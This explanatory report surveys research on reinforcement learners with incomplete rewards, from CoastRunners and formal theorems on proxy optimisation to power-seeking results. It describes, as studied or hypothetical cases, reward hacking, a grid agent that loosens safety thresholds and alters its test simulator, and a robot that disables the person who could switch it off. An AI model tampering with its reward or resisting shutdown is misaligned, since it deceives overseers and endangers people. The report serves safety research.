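# Would a reinforcement learner with an incomplete reward do harm if given wide access to the world?

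## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Engineers have long used it to train programs that play games and control robots, and AI companies now use it to train language models that write software, browse the web and operate computers. The reward rarely captures everything its designers want. Researchers disagree about what would happen if a program with an incomplete reward had wide access to the world. Some expect it to damage whatever the reward leaves out, while others expect early reinforcement learners, at least, to be too limited to find the harmful strategies.

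### The learning loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a loop between an agent, which makes decisions, and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. Formally, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent learns by changing its policy in response to experience.

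One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or go home to recharge, and those three options make up its action space, the set of actions open to it. Each can earns +1. Each time the battery dies and a person has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. A robot that always searched would do well for a while and then strand itself, so the next reward alone is a poor thing to maximise. The agent's target is the return, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards weighted less:

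$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, while at γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps from now counts about 39% as much as the next one. Most environments involve chance, so the best policy is the one with the highest *expected* return.

The agent has to learn which policy that is. In the classic setup, which The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* criticizes, the agent starts out knowing only which actions are possible. It begins with an uninformed policy, usually an untrained neural network, which reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what the designers want. The agent improves through exploration, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A common method is to usually take the action that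 looks best and occasionally take a random one. An agent that never explores may follow a poor policy forever, but exploration may cause irreversible damage, as the textbook section *Reinforcement Learning Problem* warns.

### How developers build current agents

To build the most capable agents of 2026, developers first train a large network to predict huge amounts of human data, mostly text, and then apply reinforcement learning to the resulting pretrained model. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), including prompts and preference data for the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason at length before they answer, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

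The same loop applies to the tool-using agents in *SENTINEL* (2026). Their actions include tool calls, which are requests to another program, and their observations are what comes back. The agents receive rewards for whole tasks or for intermediate steps. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) starts with a pretrained language model as the policy, which then learns to maximise discounted return, as the can-collecting robot does.

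The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formalizes an older way of fine-tuning language models on human preferences as a decision problem with a single step. The model writes an answer, receives a score, and the episode ends. Agentic training runs over many steps, in an environment that the model sees only in part and can change through its actions. Only a model trained over many steps can learn that an action with no immediate payoff makes a later reward possible.

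Pretraining also matters to the disagreement, because it could make harm either less or more likely. A pretrained model starts with many human habits, plausibly including that of not wrecking things while pursuing a goal. It also starts with much of what people know about gaining access to places.

### What a reward leaves out

The true objective is what the designers want, including what they never wrote down. The proxy reward is the reward the agent trains on, and it only approximates the true objective. It can measure the wrong thing. Sutton and Barto, for example, advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture them even at the cost of losing the game. A proxy reward can also leave out something the designers want. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a maze robot earns +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting.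 Escaping after ten steps earns the same return as escaping after ten thousand, so the reward omits the speed the designer wanted. An underspecified reward is a proxy reward that, like this one, has no term for some of the things the designers care about.

Rewards for current agents have such gaps too. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a tool-using agent gets an immediate negative reward, and the run ends, if it formats a tool call incorrectly. Otherwise, a language model judge, aided by code, gives 1.0 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for anything else. This reward is sensible for teaching tool use, but it has no separate term for other changes the agent makes, so those changes affect the reward only if the judge counts them against completion. The environments are synthetic, so no one is harmed if the judge overlooks them.

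The best-known illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race fast, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would track the informal goal and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players and higher than any ordinary run to the finish could have.

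That clip shows two kinds of failure. The circling is reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend. The collisions are closer to side effects, meaning damage to things the reward leaves out, done while pursuing reward. Both failures stayed inside the game because the agent could only make moves in the game, such as steering into another boat. It had no way to delete a file or spend money. The episode therefore gives good evidence that a learner will exploit a badly chosen score, but almost none about how much damage a learner can do.

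### Access and the scale of harm

*Setting ourselves up for exploitation* notes that the risk from unintended behaviour depends on the agent's environment. The same circling policy could cause a collision if it steered a real boat in a real harbour. Broad access means an action space that extends beyond the task, such as one that includes a command line, the internet, money or a robot body. Access is a matter of degree, and an agent that can only run tests on a copy of some code has little of it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement promotes for computer and browser use, can have a lot, depending on which accounts its user has left logged in.

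"Harm" covers losses of very different sizes, and people on both sides sometimes support a claim about one size with evidence about another. A rough scale has three levels:

- Wasted resources. The boat belongs here: OpenAI lost some computing time and got a benchmark score that did not measure racing. The loss falls on whoever ran the agent.
- Damage to other people's property or systems. When OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and office settings, the potentially destructive actions it looked for included unauthorised transactions and data loss. Some of this is reversible, some is not, and the victims may never have agreed to the agent's presence.
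- Catastrophe, meaning mass death or damage to society that people cannot repair. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 discusses one route to it, through AI systems on which people rely heavily, which have extensive access to sensitive assets and which can both act on their own towards goals and conceal what they do. Anthropic rates the overall alignment risk from this model as very low.

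This report is about harm that nobody asked for. Deliberate misuse, such as a person using a model to design a weapon, can also end in catastrophe, but it raises a separate question.

Wide access requires two more terms. An instrumental goal is something, such as resources or continued operation, that an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. Recharging is a harmless example for the can-collecting robot. It earns no reward, but a good policy may include it because a robot with a flat battery collects no cans. Reward tampering is changing the process that produces or delivers the reward instead of doing the task. Sutton and Barto rule it out by assumption, treating the computation of reward as part of the environment and beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. Designers can rely on that assumption in a board game, but much less when the agent has a command line on the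 machine that computes its reward.

### Five problems from 2016

People have long worried about misspecified goals in very powerful machines, but for a long time few connected those worries to systems that engineers could run. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to make that connection in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They thought talk of superintelligence had led to unnecessary speculation, and they focused instead on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They sorted accidents by where the process went wrong and illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

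| Where the fault lies | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer specified the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster |
| The designer specified the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision, so that it finds no messes |
| Evaluating the true objective costs too much to do often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, having had little chance to ask |
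| The objective is right but the learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | Carry office habits onto a factory floor where they are dangerous |

An underspecified reward leads most directly to the first row. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but an office contains many other breakable things, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list them all. A blanket ban on side effects would not work either. In the textbook section *Social Impact*, a delivery robot should not run over cats, but if it works outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. According to the 2016 paper, the designer wants something closer to "do the task, subject to common-sense constraints", but common sense is hard to write as a number.

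A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small grid-based games. Both of the learning algorithms in its experiments learned to optimise the visible reward quite well, but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The paper presents this as expected, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the difference.

Amodei and colleagues also made points that support each side of the later argument. They classed side effects and reward hacking as faults that lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so more training would not fix them. They expected the risk to grow as agents and environments became more complex and as systems went from recommending actions to controlling things directly. In the same passage, they acknowledged that an agent might have to be quite sophisticated before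 it could hack its reward dangerously, and suggested this as a reason the problems had been studied so little.

### Three questions in one

Whether a reinforcement learner with an incomplete reward would do harm depends on three things that can come apart.

1. Is the best policy under the reward harmful? This concerns the reward, the action space and the environment, and no actual learner comes into it. For CoastRunners, circling beat finishing whether or not any agent ever discovered the lagoon.
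2. Would a trained system pursue that policy? Training leaves behind a particular network with particular habits, which need not amount to a search for the highest reward in every new situation. OpenAI suggested that a boat agent which learned by imitating people would have finished the race, since nearly all people try to. A pretrained model has done something like that imitation on a vast scale before its first reward arrives.
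3. Could it find that policy, and how soon? The answer depends on how much the agent can try, how far ahead it can plan, what it already knows, and the optimisation pressure on it, meaning how hard and how capably training pushes the policy towards higher proxy reward. The lagoon was easy to find. Ordinary steering led there, and crashing cost nothing.

The prediction that a learner will do harm by optimising its reward holds only if the answer to all three questions is yes. One no is enough to doubt the prediction, but the answer has to stay no as agents improve and people give them more access. Exploration can also cause harm, because an agent that tries things at random can break something valuable even if no harmful policy would maximise its reward and it isn't pursuing anything in particular.

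Those who expect harm argue that a learner has no incentive to protect anything its reward omits, so the best policy will sacrifice those things whenever doing so helps the task even slightly. They add that wide access creates many more opportunities for such sacrifices and makes resources, continued operation and control over the reward itself useful for almost any task.

Those who expect early learners to stay harmless reply that real learners have limited computation and experience, so they don't find the best policy, and that seriously harmful strategies are hard to find. They expect clumsy, visible failures to come first, which would give designers time to correct the reward.

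## How an incomplete reward can make damage the best policy

Whether the best policy under a reward is harmful depends on the reward and the world, so researchers can study the question mathematically before anyone trains an agent. Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad for them.

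The usual explanation for why an agent would damage something its reward ignores is that the thing takes up space, time, money or attention that the agent could use to earn reward. A cleaning robot whose reward has no term for vases gains nothing from the breakage itself, but it might gain from the space the vase takes up.

### Goods that compete for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this explanation into a model. In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes share a constraint: raising any one of them uses up some of what is feasible, so at the limit an agent can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

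The designer's true utility increases with every attribute. The proxy increases with some of them and leaves out the rest, because the designer cannot list them all. The agent starts from some initial state and changes the world gradually, staying within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model includes no other details about the agent, so the results don't depend on its learning algorithm.

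Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the room this freed under the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The proxy would go up, so the state was not final. The agent does not have to be hostile, or even represent the thing it is using up.

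Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may still be optimal. If an attribute's minimum is tolerable, driving the attribute there does little harm.

### A worked example

Suppose output x and another good y share a budget of 10, so x + y = 10. In a factory, x might be spending on production and y spending on maintenance. The true value is √x + √y, so the first units of each are worth more than later ones. The proxy is √x, which omits y. The factory starts at x = 2.

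| x | y | Proxy √x | True value √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the true value rises with the proxy, because the factory was spending too little on production and the agent corrects this. After x = 5 the true value falls while the proxy keeps rising, and by x = 8 the true value is back at its starting level. Nothing in the proxy marks the turning point. The final step, from x = 9.9 to x = 10, is the worst. An agent that maximises the proxy takes this step because it adds about 0.016 to the proxy, even though it lowers the true value by about 0.30.

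Now suppose the agent has access to only part of the budget and cannot push x above 6. With the same incomplete reward, the true value ends at 4.45, which is better than the starting point and very close to the best possible. Any cap between 2 and 8 would leave the owner better off than having no agent, and any cap above 8 would leave them worse off. In practice, the owner would have trouble finding this threshold, because doing so requires measuring what they left out of the reward.

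The damage also depends on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that more of a counted attribute always means more proxy reward. If the reward reached its maximum at x = 5, the agent would have no incentive to increase x further. The essay *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* suggests that Russell's claim is likely to hold when the agent maximises something to unusual levels, but less obviously holds when a variable need only take a plausible value.

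### When the loss has no limit

The loss in the factory example is bounded because y cannot fall below zero. The true value never drops below 3.16, about a quarter less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger result, Theorem 2, gives the two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact, meaning roughly that it is closed and doesn't stretch off to infinity. Push the world far enough in any direction and it becomes either impossible or undesirable.
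- At least one of the unmentioned attributes must have a low enough lower bound, so that things get sufficiently bad before it stops falling.

Without compactness, the trade need not do harm. If the true value in the example were x + y, it would stay at 10 even if y could fall without limit, because moving a unit from y to x would add as much value as it removed. Diminishing returns make the trade harmful, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that they suffice for compactness when, among other technical conditions, utility and resource costs both add up across attributes.

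The size of the loss depends on how far y can fall. Suppose y can go below zero, as a bank balance can, and the true value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that numbers nearer to zero are better. At x = 2 and y = 8, the value is about −0.14. If the bank stops the overdraft at −5, the agent finishes with a value of about −148. If the bank stops it at −10, the value is about −22,000. These numbers have no natural unit, but the second loss is far larger even though the reward and the agent are the same.

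In the model, broad access reduces the lower bounds on attributes of the world. If an agent cannot log in to a bank account, the lower bound on the balance is its current level, but with the password the bound drops to zero or lower. Broad access can lower many such bounds at once, including those of attributes nobody considered when writing the reward. The theorem takes the bounds as inputs, so how low they go in a given deployment is an empirical question.

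Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes, which are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Limited user attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. When the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, the true value rises, levels off and then falls as the system optimizes the proxy. The same happens with every other pair. The best attainable total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the proxy is the plain sum of revenue and engagement, those two end at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss for the community is serious but finite, since the limit on the sum of squares keeps every attribute between −10 and 10.

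One way to avoid the damage in this model is to forbid the agent from changing anything its reward leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the factory, though, the whole budget is already in use, so this rule would leave the agent nothing to do. In a real setting, someone would also have to protect a large and unknown list of attributes.

The other solution is for a person to keep updating the proxy so that it rewards whatever currently matters most at the margin. At x = 2, an extra unit of budget is worth about twice as much in production as in maintenance, so rewarding production is right. At x = 5 the two are equal, and the person should stop or change the reward. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources, prevent anyone from altering its reward, or change the world faster than people can react. If the agent could waste resources, it could destroy a huge amount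 of y for a tiny gain in x, and the only plan that is safe in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately.

### Weaker forms of the same problem

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a milder conclusion from milder assumptions. Their agent divides limited effort among many qualities of its work, and the evaluator measures only some of them. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on the designer's real priorities, which training may have instilled to some degree. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality and usually puts in less, so its overall result is worse than the best possible.

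The theorem compares the outcome with the best possible one, so it applies even to a coding agent that fixes every bug but writes poor documentation. That agent's user may still be much better off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare the final state with the starting point, so their result bears more directly on harm.

Wang and Huang also argue that tools make the problem worse. Each new tool adds a quality to check, such as whether the agent used it correctly, and each pair of tools can add another, such as whether the output of one suited the other. If every pair does, there are at least 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and at least 5,050 with 100. An evaluator that checks five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and at most about 10% with 100. This is a good reason to expect rewards for tool-using agents to be less complete than rewards for chatbots.

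In Wang and Huang's model, the distortion can shrink again as coverage falls towards zero, unless the evaluation is the only thing driving the agent. If the evaluator measured nothing, every quality would keep its proper weight relative to the others, and the agent would divide its effort as the designer wanted. The model therefore doesn't support their inference that the distortion grows without limit.

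Errors in a proxy can also make it fail, even without any competition for resources. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a proxy as the true goal plus an error. The option with the highest proxy score is then either very good or very badly mismeasured. If large errors are much rarer than large successes, choosing the top score is sensible. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a *lower* true value.

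That result concerns how often extreme errors occur, which a designer who has tested only ordinary cases will know little about. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the common assumption that the goal and the error are statistically independent. They found that when neither has a heavy tail, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect.

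### From poor results to catastrophe

None of this yet amounts to a catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge that most recorded reward hacking has been benign, but they set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent would do much worse. They do this by calculating how much information about the true objective a reward must contain to be safe.

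In the paper's model, an outcome is a whole course of events. For a coding agent, it might be the entire future sequence of requests, incoming data and test logs. The environment determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. A true reward function scores every outcome between −1 and 1, and the proxy is another function that scores the same outcomes. Both depend only on what happens, not on what the agent does to bring it about, so the paper calls these objectives consequentialist. The designer first chooses the proxy. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

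They define catastrophe using two reference points:

- The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward from an uninformed policy. A humanoid robot that runs an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage.
- The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward that has nothing to do with the true one. Give a superintelligent robot a random function of its camera images to maximise, and it will rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images, with no regard for whether people can live in it.

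In the cases that concern Marklund and colleagues, V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They set a safety threshold V† somewhere between the two and count performance below it as catastrophic. (The lowest threshold they allow is V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an unrelated reward.)

"Catastrophic" is a technical term here. If the threshold were set at V₀, an agent would count as catastrophic for doing slightly worse than a robot lying on the floor. The definition matches mass death or irreparable damage to society only if performance near V̄ is that bad. It also concerns an average over possible environments and possible true rewards, so it doesn't identify any particular disaster.

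Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, people keep running the grid as they do now. If it acts at random, it will probably struggle to write a change that anyone accepts. Now suppose a highly capable agent maximises a reward for having few outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds. To keep passing the tests, it alters the simulator, which is a form of reward tampering. The grid now looks more reliable than ever, but it is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

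This is a thought experiment, but it has the same structure as the factory example. The reward omits the safety margin, so the agent reduces that margin to lower the outage count. Unlike poor maintenance in the factory, a thin safety margin may do no harm for years and then cause a great deal at once.

### How many bits a safe reward needs

Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues puts a minimum on the information that the proxy r̂ must carry about the true reward r* if the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold:

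$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;\times\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the two rewards, in bits. A designer who describes their preferences in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. The right-hand side is the product of two factors.

The KL factor measures how much better than chance the designer's choices have to be. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here the distributions are those of two weighted coins, which come up heads with probability t (the threshold) and b (the baseline, V̄ + σ̄/2). The formula is t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)). With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, it gives 2.33 bits. As a rough check, picking out one option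 in a hundred takes about 6.6 bits, and the designer needs to succeed only about half the time.

The attainability factor is there because a good outcome is no use if the agent cannot bring it about. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a fully informed agent could produce it in a given environment, and this probability is averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. The factor is one divided by the largest such average. If the most attainable outcome has an average probability of one in a million, the factor is a million.

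Marklund and colleagues work through a simplified case that shows why the two multiply. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group is attainable in the real environment. The agent will find that group and pick the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group is attainable, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome highest in about half of the groups. Knowing which outcomes are good in one group reveals nothing about the others, so each group requires 2.33 bits on average, for a total of about 2.3 million bits.

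Marklund and colleagues don't put numbers like these into their formula, but doing so shows how much depends on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, the minimum is:

| Best attainability of any outcome | Baseline 0.01 | Baseline 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 9,000 bits |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 9 million bits |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 9 trillion bits |

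Making the baseline 10,000 times smaller raises the requirement less than fourfold, but making outcomes a thousand times less attainable raises it a thousandfold. The strength of the argument therefore depends mostly on how attainable the outcomes are, unless the baseline is extremely small.

An amount of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Designers could collect that much information about preferences by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Each choice carries at most one bit, so they would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but feasible. For 2.3 trillion bits, they would need about 290 comparisons from every person alive. Human text might provide the information with less effort. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, although only part of what those tokens convey concerns what people value.

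Marklund and colleagues use much larger numbers. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the grid agent might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome in full is different from conveying which outcomes are safe. For the KL factor to reach terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be so rare that the baseline was around one in 2 to the power of several trillion. That is conceivable, since the share of all possible strings of letters that form a readable book is also vanishingly small. But the theorem doesn't establish that safe outcomes are this rare.

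### What generalisation does to the bound

If a designer conveys that a stable grid is good when demand is 40 gigawatts, most people would infer that it is also good at 41. The simplified case in Theorem 1 rules out this inference because it treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent draws from the same distribution, so learning one reward gives no information about the others.

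Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The agent knows which outcomes belong together, so one piece of information is enough to determine the reward for the whole cell. The bound has the same form, but the attainability factor now uses the chance of reaching *any* outcome in the cell.

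Marklund and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to help much. They consider a deterministic environment in which either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are. A cell is then as likely to be attainable as any outcome in it. If that probability is one in a million, the requirement stays at 2.3 million bits.

Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%. If no cell does better, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 3.7. The truth presumably lies between these extremes. A grid operator can reach a stable grid by many routes, and when one fails, another is often still available, but some problems, such as a fuel shortage, may block many of them at once. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation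 to future work, so the size of the bound for a real agent is still unknown.

The complexity of human values alone doesn't settle the question either. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values have high algorithmic complexity, meaning that no short description captures them. He stressed in a later note that this complexity matters for what an AI has to *want*, and that he had not claimed a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. Pretrained models have already absorbed a lot of information about what people want, and designers can use it when building a reward, for example by having a model judge the results. This makes the information much easier to supply, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting proxy ranks outcomes correctly in the unusual situations that a strong optimiser would seek out.

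### The assumptions behind the strong conclusion

Besides independence across outcomes, Theorem 1 assumes that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable. This second assumption may not hold, because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, as *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) points out. If a robot finds an intact vase in the middle of a room, somebody has probably been walking around it. The states closest to the present one are often easy to reach and are also better than average, so a capable agent may have good outcomes within reach more often than the theorem allows. Designers can also learn about the true reward from how people have arranged the world, and the 2019 paper uses this information to train agents that avoid side effects nobody had mentioned.

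A second assumption is that the designer fixes the reward before learning anything about the environment. In the case with a million groups, most of the 2.3 million bits are used for groups that never become attainable. A designer who could find out which group was attainable would need only a few bits to deal with it. Marklund and colleagues accept that specifying everything up front is "clearly not optimal". They suggest that the designer could give feedback while the agent works, or that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. These approaches may be impractical if the agent acts too fast or if the damage comes before anyone notices.

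Theorem 1 depends just as much on the agent knowing the environment completely and finding the exact policy that maximises the proxy. It no longer applies under less optimisation pressure, and Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably limited agent can do better than an uninformed policy even when the proxy carries very little information. Catastrophe in their model comes from extraordinary competence, so someone who expects early learners to be clumsy can accept Theorem 1 in full.

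Finally, the reward in the model scores only outcomes. A rule such as "never change a protective threshold without an engineer's approval" is about the agent's actions, and it may be short and easy to state. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines", but they also note that developers often freeze a system's parameters before deployment, and that a frozen system no longer explicitly optimises such an objective. Whether a frozen system still behaves as though it were optimising the objective depends on its training, which their theorem doesn't cover.

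So the strong conclusion holds for a perfectly informed maximiser of a fixed reward over outcomes, in a world where knowing the value of one outcome tells you little about the other reachable ones. Few current systems fit that description closely. The weaker conclusion is that a strong optimiser will tend to use up whatever its reward leaves out. This requires only that what the reward counts and what it omits depend on the same resources, and that the proxy always gives more reward for more of what it counts. The weaker conclusion applies much more widely, but it doesn't establish how large the damage would be.

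### Can designers patch the flaws?

Designers could try to fix each of these failures with a simple change to the reward. They could reward the factory agent for maintenance and penalise the grid agent for loosening safety thresholds. In the factory, this solves the problem completely because only two goods exist.

Marklund and colleagues agree that no single bad outcome is inevitable and that designers can typically patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems also imply that patching individual failures is not enough, since they hold for every proxy that leaves out at least one attribute. If a reward omits fifty attributes, adding one leaves forty-nine that the agent can still sacrifice to increase its reward.

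*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argues that patched failures tend to come back in a similar form. If designers forbid a behaviour they dislike, a reward-maximising agent will often be motivated to choose the closest strategy that the ban doesn't cover, which may be just as dangerous. If the grid agent were forbidden to edit its thresholds, for example, it might recalibrate the sensors so that readings never reach them. *Nearest unblocked* adds that the problem recurs whenever the agent gains new options after a patch. Broad access therefore makes patching less reliable, because a reward that designers have tested thoroughly in a narrow setting may fail again when the agent gets another tool.

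Practical experience fits this argument to some extent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases, reports that most experienced developers expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and it recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing. Wang and Huang likewise describe fixes to reward models that led to new kinds of gaming in places nobody was monitoring. However, a collection of failures can't show how often patching succeeds, because a reward that works after its third revision is less likely to be written up.

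How well patching works depends largely on how much each patch covers. A ban on one specific edit removes one strategy but leaves similar ones available. A rule that an engineer must approve every change to protective equipment, sensors or simulators removes thousands of strategies, including many that nobody has thought of. Broad patches like this work on whole cells in the terms of Theorem 2, so the argument that designers can never list enough failures is much weaker against them. Designers still have to draw the boundaries of those cells correctly, because the agent gains from any gap.

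## Why wide access gives reasons to take resources and interfere with the reward

The factory and grid agents did damage because of particular gaps in their rewards. According to a broader argument, resources, continued operation and control over the reward help with almost any goal, so an agent with enough freedom will have reasons to pursue them under almost any reward.

### The robot that fetches coffee

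In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun posted "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion piece he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that evolution gave people their drive to dominate, and that machines would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. Stuart Russell and others disagreed in a public exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces.

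Russell replied with a toy decision problem. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it gets the coffee, but the agent can press a button that disables that person. If the risk of being switched off is 1%, pressing the button raises the chance of getting the coffee from 99% to 100%, so the optimal policy is to press it. In the copy of the exchange on Parlons Futur, Russell stresses that the agent needs no hatred, emotions or survival instinct to do this, and calls the point a simple mathematical observation.

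LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. He said designers could also add terms to the objective when they saw unforeseen bad behaviour, and that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.

A large enough penalty for pressing the button does fix Russell's toy problem. But it is a patch, and adding a term to the reward later works only if the agent doesn't prevent the change. LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee is stronger, because an agent whose objective ends gains little from staying switched on afterwards, although it still gains from staying on until then.

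Alex Turner, who later worked on the mathematics of this question, thought the participants had talked past each other. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he wrote that they should have first specified an environment and a set of beliefs about the agent's objective, then debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to do it.

### How often keeping options open is optimal

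Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) worked out part of the answer in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They specify an environment's states, its actions and the results of those actions, but not the reward, and ask which actions are optimal under most possible rewards.

Suppose an agent can go left to an end state A, where it stays forever, or right to a junction that leads to three other end states, B, C and D. Going left might stand for letting somebody switch it off. The rewards of the four end states are independent draws from the same distribution, and the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the end state matters. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal three times in four.

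With *n* end states on the right instead of three, the probability becomes n/(n + 1), which is 91% for ten end states and 99.9% for a thousand. Wide access matters because an agent that can use the internet or spend money can bring about many more lasting situations than one confined to a single folder, and it can no longer bring about any of them once somebody shuts it down.

The result holds only if the agent gives weight to later rewards. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the rewards at A and the junction. Either is equally likely to be higher, so the preference for going right disappears.

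Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the ways of reassigning its values to different states, so they don't need the rewards to be independent draws. Four different values can go to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest value lands on A in six of them and on B, C or D in the other 18, so going right is better in 18 of the 24 whatever the four values are. In their theorems, "most" refers to this kind of count over reassignments.

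They also define power formally, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

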